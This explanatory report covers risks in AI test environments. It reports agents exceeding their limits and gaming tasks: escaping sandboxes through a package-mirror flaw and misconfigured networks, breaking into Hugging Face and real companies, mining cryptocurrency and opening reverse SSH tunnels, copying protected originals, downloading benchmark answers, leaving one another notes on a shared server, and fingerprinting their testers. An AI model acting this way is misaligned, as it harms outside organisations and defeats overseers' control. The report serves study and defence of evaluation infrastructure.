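# Risks from AI test environments: data leaks, misuse of sandboxes and harm outside the test

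## What a test environment for AI is, and three ways it can cause harm

A test environment for AI is a computer system in which people run a model, give it tasks and tools, and record what it does. AI companies and outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, use these environments to test models before release. Much of the testing is for abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computers. Testers usually test an agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work through many steps on its own. Because an agent writes code and runs it before any person has read it, testers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its code and actions from affecting anything outside.

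A machine with no connections would come close to that ideal, but it would make a poor test because the agent needs a model to drive it, software to install, targets to attack and a way to score the result. Most of these need a connection, which could also be a way out of the test environment.

### One run from start to finish

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it starts with a prompt. Many tests of hacking skill use capture-the-flag tasks. The prompt describes a fictional scenario and tells the model that a secret piece of text, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that such tasks don't specify a method.

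The model itself usually stays outside the sandbox. It produces text, including requests to use a tool. A control program turns each request into a command, sends it into the sandbox and returns the output. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses this design in Inspect, its open-source testing framework. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, presents the separation as a security measure, because nothing happens in the sandbox unless the control program starts it. The institute also foresaw agents attacking the control program from within the sandbox, and was still considering defences.

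Each task in Inspect gets its own sandbox, and a hacking exercise may have another container as the target. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for this part of Inspect, explains that a tool's own code runs in the control program, and only the work that the tool passes on runs in the sandbox. A web-search tool can therefore reach the internet even if the sandbox cannot. METR's *Isolation Levels*, from the software manual of a nonprofit evaluator, warns that the same is true of search and code tools that a model's provider runs on its own servers. Testers should treat switching on such a tool as granting network access.

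The network boundary is the set of rules that control a sandbox's outbound access, meaning its ability to send traffic to outside systems. The rules may block all traffic, allow it only to named destinations on an allow-list, or allow all of it. Supporting services provide what a strict boundary keeps out. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its own setup in a technical report on its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Each run had a separate container, typically with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. The containers got software packages from an internal server, called a package mirror, so they did not have to contact the internet themselves. Some runs could also read internet content through a centrally controlled web cache.

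When the agent finishes, a grader, often a simple program, checks the answer. The record of the run, called a transcript, goes into storage, but it can't help protect anyone until someone reads it. Anthropic found break-ins dating back to April 2026 only when its staff searched old transcripts in July.

A grader for a capture-the-flag task only compares text, so it cannot detect how the agent got the flag. This leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning a task's score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI gives an example from training, where the score also shapes the model's later behaviour. An agent had to rebuild a software library without access to the original, but a flaw in the set-up let it write files to the place where the original was stored. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned the reward, and the training reinforced the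 trick. OpenAI concedes that the line between reward hacking and acceptable behaviour is hard to draw in training, since people often want an agent to find clever shortcuts.

### Containers, virtual machines and the indirect way out

A container is a group of processes that run on the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. The kernel keeps them apart from other processes and limits what they can use. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer of software called the hypervisor separates it from the host.

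Containers and virtual machines differ in what a program must get past to escape. The University of Cambridge's provisional guide for software staff, *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, explains that a program in a container needs a way through the kernel's separation to reach the host, and that kernel flaws have allowed this in practice. A program in a virtual machine must first defeat isolation that the hardware enforces. As METR notes, sandboxes share machines, and code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, so an escape from one container can expose other containers on the same machine. UK AISI offers a virtual-machine version of its toolkit for high-risk tests.

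UK AISI's protocol rates a sandbox's isolation separately for tools (what the model may use and run), host (how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on) and network (what the sandbox can contact). A well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection has strong host isolation but weak network isolation.

An agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access may still be able to get online through a service that the sandbox can contact. For example, a sandbox may be allowed to contact only a package mirror, which ordinarily fetches packages from the internet. If a flaw lets an agent choose the address that the mirror contacts, the agent can reach the internet through the mirror, and the rules on the sandbox itself don't prevent it. Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery. OpenAI's agents used one to get online through the mirror in May 2026. OpenAI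 concludes in its report that banning direct access is not enough where runs can reach and exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links.

A service can also cause trouble even if it has no flaws. The University of Cambridge guide points out that an agent can misuse its access to a service on the allow-list. The list controls where traffic goes, but not how the agent uses the services it reaches.

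### Why testers remove safeguards and add realism

Companies place misuse classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or outputs, around their released models. These filters interfere with capability tests. If a filtered model fails at a hacking task, testers cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it, and they need to know how skilled the model is to decide how strong the filter must be. OpenAI and Anthropic both give roughly this reason for testing models without the filters.

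Developers remove more safeguards for some tests than for others. The Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

The drawback is that a model with fewer restraints than any customer would get works on attack tasks, so containment has to prevent the harm that those restraints would otherwise block. Anthropic accepts that the practice is safe only if the containment is adequate, and says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. OpenAI reran the kind of test that had gone wrong, this time with the software and standing instructions that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use, and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.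 A reduction is plausible, but the exact factor deserves some caution because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and both companies have an interest in showing that their products are safer than their test models.

Realism serves the same purpose as removing the filters. Testers learn little about real attacks from a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills, if its companies and machines look fake. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, the results may be misleading.

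OpenAI's *o1 system card* reports that Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, looked for such a difference in o1-preview, a model from 2024. Apollo gave the model a goal and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In one version of the test, the model found evidence that it would be deployed only if it complied with the developers. The other version was identical, except that the model found evidence that it was already deployed, with little oversight. o1-preview sometimes chose the developers' option during testing and gave its own deployment as the reason. Apollo used toy settings and pushed the model hard towards its goal, so the results are evidence that the model can behave this way, but not of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

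Realism also adds risk, because the more closely a range resembles the internet, the less an agent can tell from appearances which of the two it has reached. Anthropic makes this point about its own incidents. Its prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and when the models reached real companies, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. A model can therefore do real damage because it wrongly believes it is in a test. Live internet access makes a test about as realistic as it can be, and Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

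### Three harms and three causes

Data can leak in several directions. It leaks into the test when an agent finds a published answer to its task, and out of the test when test material or secrets end up elsewhere. It leaks to the agent when the sandbox exposes information the agent doesn't need, such as details of the testers' systems or a credential (a password, key or token that grants access to a system). In one run at OpenAI, a signing key for the package mirror ended up on an outside site. Agents had used that key to forge administrator access.

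Misuse means using the test environment for a purpose its owners did not intend. Agents do this, as when OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on the package mirror in May 2026, starting with a request for a missing file. People can do it too. For example, an employee or outside tester with access to an unfiltered model could use it to attack a target they chose themselves.

Effects on outsiders are harms to people or organisations that had no part in the test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model published a malicious software package in a public registry to solve its task. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

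How an agent gets out of a test environment also matters, because different routes need different remedies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package mirror to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face. In Anthropic's incidents, the agents did not have to break through a boundary, because their machines already had live internet access. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew about the access.

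It is easy to misconfigure a boundary in this way. Inspect's generated settings cut a container off from the network, but a tester's custom file replaces those settings entirely. According to UK AISI's manual, the container then gets outbound internet access by default unless the new file repeats the block. Someone could edit the file to change a memory limit and open the network without noticing.

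In other cases, testers grant access because the task needs it, and an agent uses it for something else. In May 2026, a training experiment at OpenAI had approved internet access through the web cache. An agent looking for a missing file searched for it on Hugging Face using another person's access token, which was already publicly exposed. Neither patching the mirror nor checking the configuration would have prevented this.

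Written limits on what an agent may touch are another safeguard, but agents don't always follow them. The prompt for a UK AISI cyber test that began on 25 July 2026 named the networks that were in scope. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A small forerunner in 2024

The OpenAI system card for o1, from September 2024, describes an early case. A version of o1-preview without the released model's extra safety training was working on a capture-the-flag task that required breaking into software in another container. A bug had kept that container from starting, which made the task impossible to solve as designed. The model scanned the test network and found that a misconfiguration had left open the control interface of the machine that ran the containers. After briefly trying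 and failing to repair the broken container, it used the interface to get the flag without attacking the intended software.

OpenAI classed this as reward hacking. It called the behaviour benign and close to ordinary troubleshooting, but also recognised elements of power-seeking. When the goal proved impossible, the model had acquired access that the task had not given it and used that access to achieve the goal. OpenAI said its infrastructure had stayed secure and did not rely on the boundary between container and host for security.

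The model had limited hacking skill. The final o1-preview, which performed about as well as the version in this run, solved 43% of the high-school-level challenges, none of the college-level ones and 7.3% of the professional ones when given 12 attempts at each. The version in this run got as far as it did because a task was broken and an interface was open, and neither is rare in a large test programme.

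The agent in the 2024 case stayed on OpenAI's own test machines, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and Anthropic's models broke into those of three other organisations.

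## What an agent can learn about its testers from inside a sandbox

UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform and asked it to work out where it was. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published on 20 April 2026, reports that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred an employee's full name and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, all without leaving the sandbox.

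### The set-up

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps such as iMessage and Telegram. OpenClaw can run commands, control a browser and write code, so it has most of the tools a person would use to examine an unfamiliar computer.

OpenClaw ran inside the sandbox, unlike the control program in Inspect, so the sandbox had to contain the agent's settings and a route to a language model. The route went through internal proxies, which are servers that pass requests on to another service. At first, UK AISI blocked all other access to outside networks.

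The prompt told OpenClaw to explore with the tools it had and to learn what it could about its deployment and the purpose behind it. After each round of prompting, the researchers tried to close the gaps the agent had found.

### Five findings and the traces behind them

The agent learned the institute's name from references to AISI in TLS certificates and in the domain names in the sandbox's network settings. A TLS certificate is a file that a server uses to prove which domain it belongs to. The server normally presents it to any program that opens an encrypted connection, so the program can read the name.

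The employee's name came from the settings for DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a domain name. Pignati (2026) explains how it got there in *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping*, a post about the experiment on the blog of the security company NeuralTrust. UK AISI ran the container on Kubernetes, software for managing large numbers of containers. The part of the system that held this container had a label derived from the operator's username. That label appeared in the container's DNS settings, so a username made up of a first name and surname would reveal both.

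Hardware identifiers and version strings in the system software revealed the specific hardware in use and the cloud provider, which Pignati names as Amazon Web Services. A container shares the host's kernel, so a program inside it can see which kernel version the host runs.

The agent learned from its own configuration files how UK AISI routes and authenticates requests to language models. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, reports that OpenClaw records which provider and model it uses, and keeps a separate file for technical details of its surroundings, such as the names of machines it can log in to. Testers can't delete all of this information, because the agent needs some of it to work.

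Pignati adds that the files held encoded references to credentials. The agent decoded them and correctly inferred that they pointed to a store of secrets at Amazon. Elsewhere in the post, Pignati writes that the agent decoded the keys themselves, which would be more serious, but that the keys were short-lived and gave only narrow access.

The agent worked out UK AISI's research history from a list of model names. The institute had fine-tuned many models (trained existing models further for its own purposes), and their names described the work. A single request through a proxy returned more than a thousand of these names. According to Pignati, they pointed to early experiments with ciphers and steganography (hiding a message inside other content), and later work on evaluation awareness and sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test). The institute says the agent's chronology of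 its research themes is accurate.

Despite the title of Pignati's post, the agent exploited no software flaw and stayed in its container. UK AISI studies real escapes separately with SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark it released in March 2026. Stronger isolation from the host would have made little difference to most of these findings. A virtual machine would have hidden the host's kernel, but the agent could have read the certificates and model names just as easily. Most of the traces, such as a username in a DNS setting, were details that an engineer has little reason to treat as secret. They became revealing once the agent collected and combined them.

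### Each fix left another route open

Pignati describes three rounds. In the first, the agent read files in the container's file system, to which it had free access, and found the username, the proxies' addresses and the references to credentials. UK AISI responded by adding a proxy beside the agent. The agent then saw only dummy keys and addresses, and the new proxy inserted the real credentials as requests passed through it. The institute also replaced the revealing DNS settings with generic ones.

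UK AISI had given the agent a proxy to use. This follows a sound principle from Anthropic's engineering post on containment, that credentials which never enter a sandbox can't leave it. But no rule forced the agent to use the proxy. Using standard tools already in the container, the agent connected directly to services on the other side and found AISI's domain name in their certificates. It did not need general internet access to do this. The institute then added firewall rules that blocked direct connections.

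The agent could still use the proxy to ask the model service for its catalogue, which is how it got the thousand model names. It couldn't access the real key, but the proxy attached that key to its requests. Hiding a credential in this way protects it from theft but doesn't limit what an agent can do with it. UK AISI's last fix was therefore an allow-list for types of request. The proxy would pass on requests to generate content and refuse requests for other information.

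Pignati mentions no further attempt by the agent after that, so it is unclear whether the last fix held. Neither account describes a change that would hide the hardware identifiers. Pignati's account is also second-hand. UK AISI's post confirms the proxy with the dummy keys and how the agent got around it, but does not describe the later fixes.

Some exposure of this kind is hard to avoid, because an agent needs a connection to its model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for securing agents on Kubernetes, blocks all traffic by default but still lets the agent reach DNS, a gateway and a model service. In UK AISI's experiment, the DNS settings and the connection to the model service both revealed information.

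### How the details could get out

The agent in the experiment was answering people who already knew the facts. The danger is in tests that connect agents to outside systems. UK AISI says many of its evaluations need services it does not control, because agents have to browse documentation, work with code repositories, use third-party tools or face hostile content on the web. Some tests deliberately give agents open internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one such cyber test in July 2026 led to agents acting against real people and organisations. An agent with either kind of access could include sensitive details in the requests it sends.

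UK AISI names two possible causes. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or file and the agent follows them. The instructions might tell the agent to report its settings. The other is the agent's own reasoning, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent with a failing connection might search the web for the full text of an error message that includes the name of an internal server. That would look like ordinary troubleshooting, and an allow-list would not stop it if the list included the search service.

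An attacker could use an employee's name to write a convincing fraudulent email, and could use a description of how UK AISI authenticates its requests to decide where to probe for weaknesses. The institute also worries that an agent could use such knowledge itself to find a way to send data to outside systems.

The company that hosts the model may receive details about the testers even if no other outside service does. When an agent reads a file, the contents normally go to the model as part of the next request. If the model runs on a company's servers, an employee's name in that file goes there too, unless the testers filter it out.

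### Recognising a test, and why an empty machine doesn't help

OpenClaw also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, based on the nature of its deployment and what it knew about UK AISI's work. The institute's name was probably an important clue, since a model that has learned about UK AISI from public text can easily guess why the institute would be running it.

UK AISI is concerned that an agent that recognises a test might behave differently, as o1-preview sometimes did in Apollo's tests, or sandbag to appear less capable. The OpenClaw experiment is evidence only that an agent can recognise a test. Pignati sees a hint of sandbagging in it, but UK AISI reports no sign that the agent held back. The agent also set out its testers' research history on request, which an agent hiding its skill would be unlikely to do.

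UK AISI doubts that stripping out every detail would work, because an empty environment can itself signal a test. A computer in ordinary use accumulates old projects, colleagues' names, half-finished files and working accounts, so a machine with none of these, only dummy keys and generic labels, doesn't look like one used for real work. Heavy restrictions can also make an agent less capable, and Pignati points out that the results may then no longer represent its performance in real use.

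Secrecy conflicts with realism more for some details than for others. An agent learns little from identifying the cloud provider, since plenty of ordinary software also runs on Amazon's servers. An invented username protects the employee and looks as natural as a real one. The list of models is harder to hide realistically. Blocking it closes a leak, but an agent in ordinary use might well be able to see such a list, so the refusal could be a clue that it is being tested. A false list would have to look plausible and agree with everything else the agent could find, including the certificates.

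UK AISI has also worked on making its simulations more convincing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used simulated scenarios that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This makes a test harder to recognise, but it also risks repeating Anthropic's incidents, in which models mistook real companies for part of an exercise.

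### One agent, told to look

The experiment involved one agent on one platform, and other agents may expose more or less. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five related agents, using several underlying models. They argue that testing a model alone misses risks that come from the tools and software around it.

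OpenClaw's design affected UK AISI's results. The agent could study the internal architecture because its settings were inside the sandbox, and it could request the list of models because it had its own route to the model service. An agent controlled from outside the sandbox, as is usual in Inspect, would ordinarily have neither the settings nor the route. It could still read the hardware identifiers and the certificates of any server it could contact. The language model also matters, but UK AISI's post does not name the one OpenClaw used.

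The instruction to explore is a more serious limit. Because UK AISI asked for this information, its results show what an agent can discover but not how often agents look without being asked. This matters less for leaks, since a prompt injection could contain the same instruction. It matters a great deal for evaluation awareness, because an agent working on a coding task may never open its DNS settings or consider who is running it.

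Some evidence suggests that agents inspect or question their surroundings without being told to. In 2024, o1-preview scanned its test network when its target was missing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in UK AISI's July 2026 test, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning whether its environment was real, although its task was to capture a flag. These are single cases and don't show how often this happens. To estimate that, testers would have to search transcripts of ordinary tasks for agents that inspected their surroundings when the task gave them no reason to.

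Testers can also use the same ability by having a model inspect their systems before running tests on them. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that its engineers had used advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations.

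## How test answers and agents' searches leak through the web

An agent that can browse during a test may find the answers as well as facts about its testers. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, are public, and copies circulate on exam-preparation sites, forums and blogs. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term search-time contamination for cases in which an agent's search returns material from the test itself that gives clues to an answer. The older kind of contamination happens in training, when a model learns from pages that contain test questions. Developers can reduce it by keeping the test out of the training data, but an agent can still look up the answers later.

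Test material can also leak through an agent's searches. An agent often pastes part of a test question into its search, so that text goes to the search service and into the transcript. If someone publishes the transcript, a later agent may find it.

Answers to older tests can be easy to find online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. For 13.8% of them, the top five results showed the correct answer and a substantial part of the question's wording. The correct answer appeared for 25.3%, though a short answer can appear on an unrelated page by chance.

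### How often agents find the answers

Han and his co-authors at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, tested three Perplexity search agents in May and June 2025. They used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name. This happened for about 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA questions, depending on the agent. In some transcripts, the agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

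The count is rough because any Hugging Face address containing "hle" counted towards the HLE figure, and copies on other sites did not count.

On HLE, one agent scored more than 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another scored more than 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is good evidence that the leaked pages helped, but the effect on the whole test is much smaller. If accuracy falls by 15 points on 3.4% of the questions, the overall score falls by about half a point. NIST, the US standards agency, cites the 15% drop without mentioning that it applies only to the contaminated questions, which makes the effect on the overall score look about 30 times larger.

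Answers may also have come from sites other than Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages had evidently helped. Some may have contained copies or discussions of the questions, but others may just have had useful information. The date filter was also unreliable for pages without a recorded date.

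In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face. They ran the Tongyi Deep Research agent on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three kinds of leak: a search result that points to the benchmark, a page with the question's wording or source, and a page with both the question and its answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped the agent. It retrieved such pages for about 24% of questions in MedMCQA, an older test that exam sites have copied widely, but for under 3% in MedQA and under 1% in the newer MedXpertQA.

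Their abstract says that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, based on 149 HLE questions. That is probably too high, because the agent found an explicit answer to only three of them, which could add at most two percentage points. The 4% appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no suspicious address came up (20.8%). The questions in the second group may be harder, which could explain some of the gap.

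### What a few leaked questions do to a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and an agent's true success rate is 50%. Ten questions leak, and the agent gets all ten right. On average, it solves 45 of the other 90, so its expected score is 55%. The ten leaks add only five points because the agent would have solved about five of those questions anyway.

More generally, if a share *l* of the questions leaks and the true success rate is *p*, the expected score is

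*p* + *l*(1 − *p*).

The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others and that the agent always uses the leaked answer correctly. If the agent's true score were still 50% but it would have failed all ten leaked questions without the leaks, its score would rise to 60%.

A high rate of leakage can have little effect on the score if the agent gets most questions right without it. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. With web search off, it scored 97%, though the model may have seen some of the questions in training. The formula gives an expected gain of 1.8 points, and the agent scored 99% with search on. Leaks matter more on tests that agents mostly fail, which are the tests people use to compare the newest models.

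### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Testers can often prevent search-time contamination on a knowledge test by turning off web search. They can't do this with BrowseComp, because its 1,266 questions measure how well agents find information on the web. Han and his co-authors had recommended benchmarks of this kind for search agents, but BrowseComp's answers leak too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for a single agent and for a system in which one agent divides the work among others. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected both results after improving its method for detecting cheating. In the multi-agent test, the new method flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions, and the model got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference equal to three questions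 out of 1,266.

For the best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. This method is too strict, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. In the example above, marking all ten leaked questions wrong would give an expected score of 45%, five points too low. Rerunning them without the leaks would give the correct 50%, provided the tester has found and blocked every copy of the answers.

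A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, depended on the leaks more. Anthropic also flagged 11 of its multi-agent answers, and only five were still correct on the second attempt. Its score fell by about half a point, to 82.07%.

These corrections are too small to change anyone's view of either model. But they cover only the cases Anthropic's detector caught, and an earlier version missed some. Leaks may also become more common as copies of the questions spread.

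### What agents' searches leave behind

A transcript can contain the test question, the agent's searches, the pages it read and its final answer. Posting it online creates a new copy of the test item, possibly with a worked solution, without any protection the original had. Han and colleagues warn that sharing search logs can spread benchmark data this way, and that small leaks add up when agents send millions of queries about the same test. They didn't measure how often later agents find such logs, so the evidence for this kind of leak is weaker than the evidence that agents find published answers.

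Outsiders need details of agents' searches to detect contamination, but publishing those details in full can cause more contamination. Han and his co-authors removed the reasoning and answer from an example in their paper to prevent further leakage, but they published the complete logs of their experiments so that others could check them. Wang and colleagues also put their results online, and their paper gives the line number of a transcript in which the agent finds a leaked answer. Both groups want companies to disclose more about their agents' searches.

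CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, found that automated reviewers were better at spotting shortcuts in transcripts when they had the intended solutions. It therefore advises benchmark developers to make solutions available in a consistent format, but to consider sharing them only on request. The same arrangement could work for transcripts.

Keeping the transcript private doesn't help with the search service, which has already received whatever the agent pasted into it.

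### Remedies and their weaknesses

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by the safeguard it bypasses. This is useful because none of the common safeguards blocks every route.

Blocking websites is the simplest defence. For HLE, Anthropic used a list of address patterns that applied to both searching and opening pages. The list covers all of Hugging Face, several sites where students share course material, and individual pages such as a post on X and a discussion on Hacker News. Someone has to find each page before it can go on the list, and a new copy at another address gets through. Blocking a whole site also removes pages that agents could legitimately use. Anthropic therefore had another Claude model read every transcript for signs of leaked answers, and staff checked the ones it flagged. An improved detector later found three more cases on HLE.

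Blocking the search tool also does not stop an agent that can reach the internet another way. CAISI found that agents had used coding tools to look up solutions to Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. NIST lists three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its o3 model. In one of them, GPT-5 used a command-line program to download a write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag it contained. NIST estimates that agents successfully cheated in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs. To prevent this, testers have to restrict the sandbox's outbound access as well as the search tool.

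Encryption can protect a benchmark's answers from an agent that finds the file, but only if the agent can't get the decryption key. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use browsers, stores its answers in Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its developers call this encryption, but anyone can reverse Base64 without a key. It hides the answer from an agent that only skims a page's source code, but not from one that recognises the format. In UK AISI's experiment, OpenClaw decoded hidden references to credentials. WebForge also returns plausible but wrong codes to agents that make common mistakes. Proper encryption is stronger, but if developers publish the key so that others can run the test, an agent may find that too. Encryption also can't protect a decrypted copy that someone has posted elsewhere.

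Marker strings, often called canary strings, are unusual pieces of text that developers put in a dataset so that others can recognise it and keep it out of training data. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which someone had removed the string. A marker can also reveal a leak that has already happened. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public files and in every item of a private set, then searches each submission for the string, including slightly altered versions. A model that reproduces it may have trained on the public files. If the model's developers never had access to those files, the private set has probably leaked, but lack of access is hard to establish when the files are open to everyone. Separate strings for the public and private sets would make the source clearer.

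*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes putting random markers in any material an agent might read to cheat on a test. If the agent repeats a marker, it has read something it had no reason to read. But an agent can read a file and use the answer without repeating the marker, so testers should look for markers in the pages and files it retrieved as well as in its final output.

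A private test set keeps questions and answers off the public web. It works best if the agent can't search the web during the test, since its searches could reveal the questions. However, outsiders without access can't check the questions for mistakes or repeat the test. Private test sets can also be stolen. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Writing new questions helps for a while, but Wang and colleagues found leaks even in recent benchmarks and attribute the leaks mainly to research papers, data-hosting sites and forum discussions.

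Testers can also give the agent a saved collection of web pages instead of the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* does this for BrowseComp, using a fixed set of documents that its developers selected. Every agent searches the same material, and nobody can add a leaked answer partway through testing. If the search engine also runs inside the test environment, queries don't go to an outside search company. A saved collection is therefore the only one of these remedies that deals with both leaked answers and leaked searches, although published transcripts remain a risk.

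However, the collection itself may contain the answers. Valyu, a research agent that appears to rely on restricted or curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions, but Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Scores also depend on the search engine. GPT-5 scored 55.9% on *BrowseComp-Plus* with one engine and 70.1% with a better one, a far larger change than any of Anthropic's corrections for leaked answers. A saved collection also lacks the live web's changing pages and broken links, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee that an agent will search the live web equally well.

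## When agents put shared test resources to unintended uses

An agent that can't search the web still has processors to run its code on and, in most set-ups, servers it shares with other agents. Developers provide these for the task, but agents have used them for other purposes. An agent in training mined cryptocurrency on its developers' machines, and OpenAI's agents used a server for software packages to post messages to each other.

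### ROME's cryptomining

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how the team built ROME, an open-source agent. The team trained ROME partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes new attempts. Each task has its own sandbox, and a small proxy is supposed to control its outbound access.

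Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptomining, which means earning cryptocurrency by doing calculations for its network. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured outbound filter or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They could see in the model's logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

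The agent had diverted some of the team's graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised costs. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network starts the connection, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it. A computer outside can then send commands back through the tunnel.

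The prompts didn't ask for mining or tunnels, and the tasks didn't require them. The team calls both "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but this explanation is thin. An instrumental action is one that helps to achieve a goal, and the researchers don't explain how mining could have helped an agent pass a programming task's tests. They ruled out the prompts as the source of the behaviour, but they don't discuss whether something in a task's files could have caused it. They know this can happen, since they later planted malicious files in code repositories to train the agent against them.

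The firewall alerts and model logs agree, which is good evidence that the agent did these things. The team's account gives no figures for the number of runs involved or the computing power used for mining, and it doesn't explain how the traffic got past the sandbox's network controls. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to a request for comment from Axios, which covered the case in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

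The researchers responded by changing the training. They collected the unsafe behaviour from all their logs and sorted it by whether the agent had done something harmful, ignored limits people had set, or hidden what it was doing. They then built tasks that contained traps. For example, a code-editing task might nudge the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. For each trap, they generated an example of an agent doing the task safely, to use in later training.

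Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model, though the paper's discussion of the incident covers only the training. Training can make an agent less likely to open a tunnel, but a strict outbound filter would block it regardless of what the agent had learned.

### How a missing file led to a message board

OpenAI's package mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory software on OpenAI's own servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the mirror on 20 April 2026.

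On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access and couldn't open them, so the task was effectively impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to make the mirror fetch material from the internet. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the mirror.

Four days later, a different agent was missing a protein-database file. The file had been left out by accident, according to the software developer Simon Willison's timeline of a talk OpenAI gave about the incident. The agent reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

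An earlier news account, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), instead describes a single model that gets stuck on a cybersecurity evaluation, discovers that it can write files to the mirror and then leaves the note. OpenAI's later written report is more detailed and describes two separate agents, as does Willison's timeline. If OpenAI's version is right, the agents were working on a spreadsheet task and a search for a protein file, neither of which is a hacking test, so stricter controls on hacking tests alone would not have prevented the first notes.

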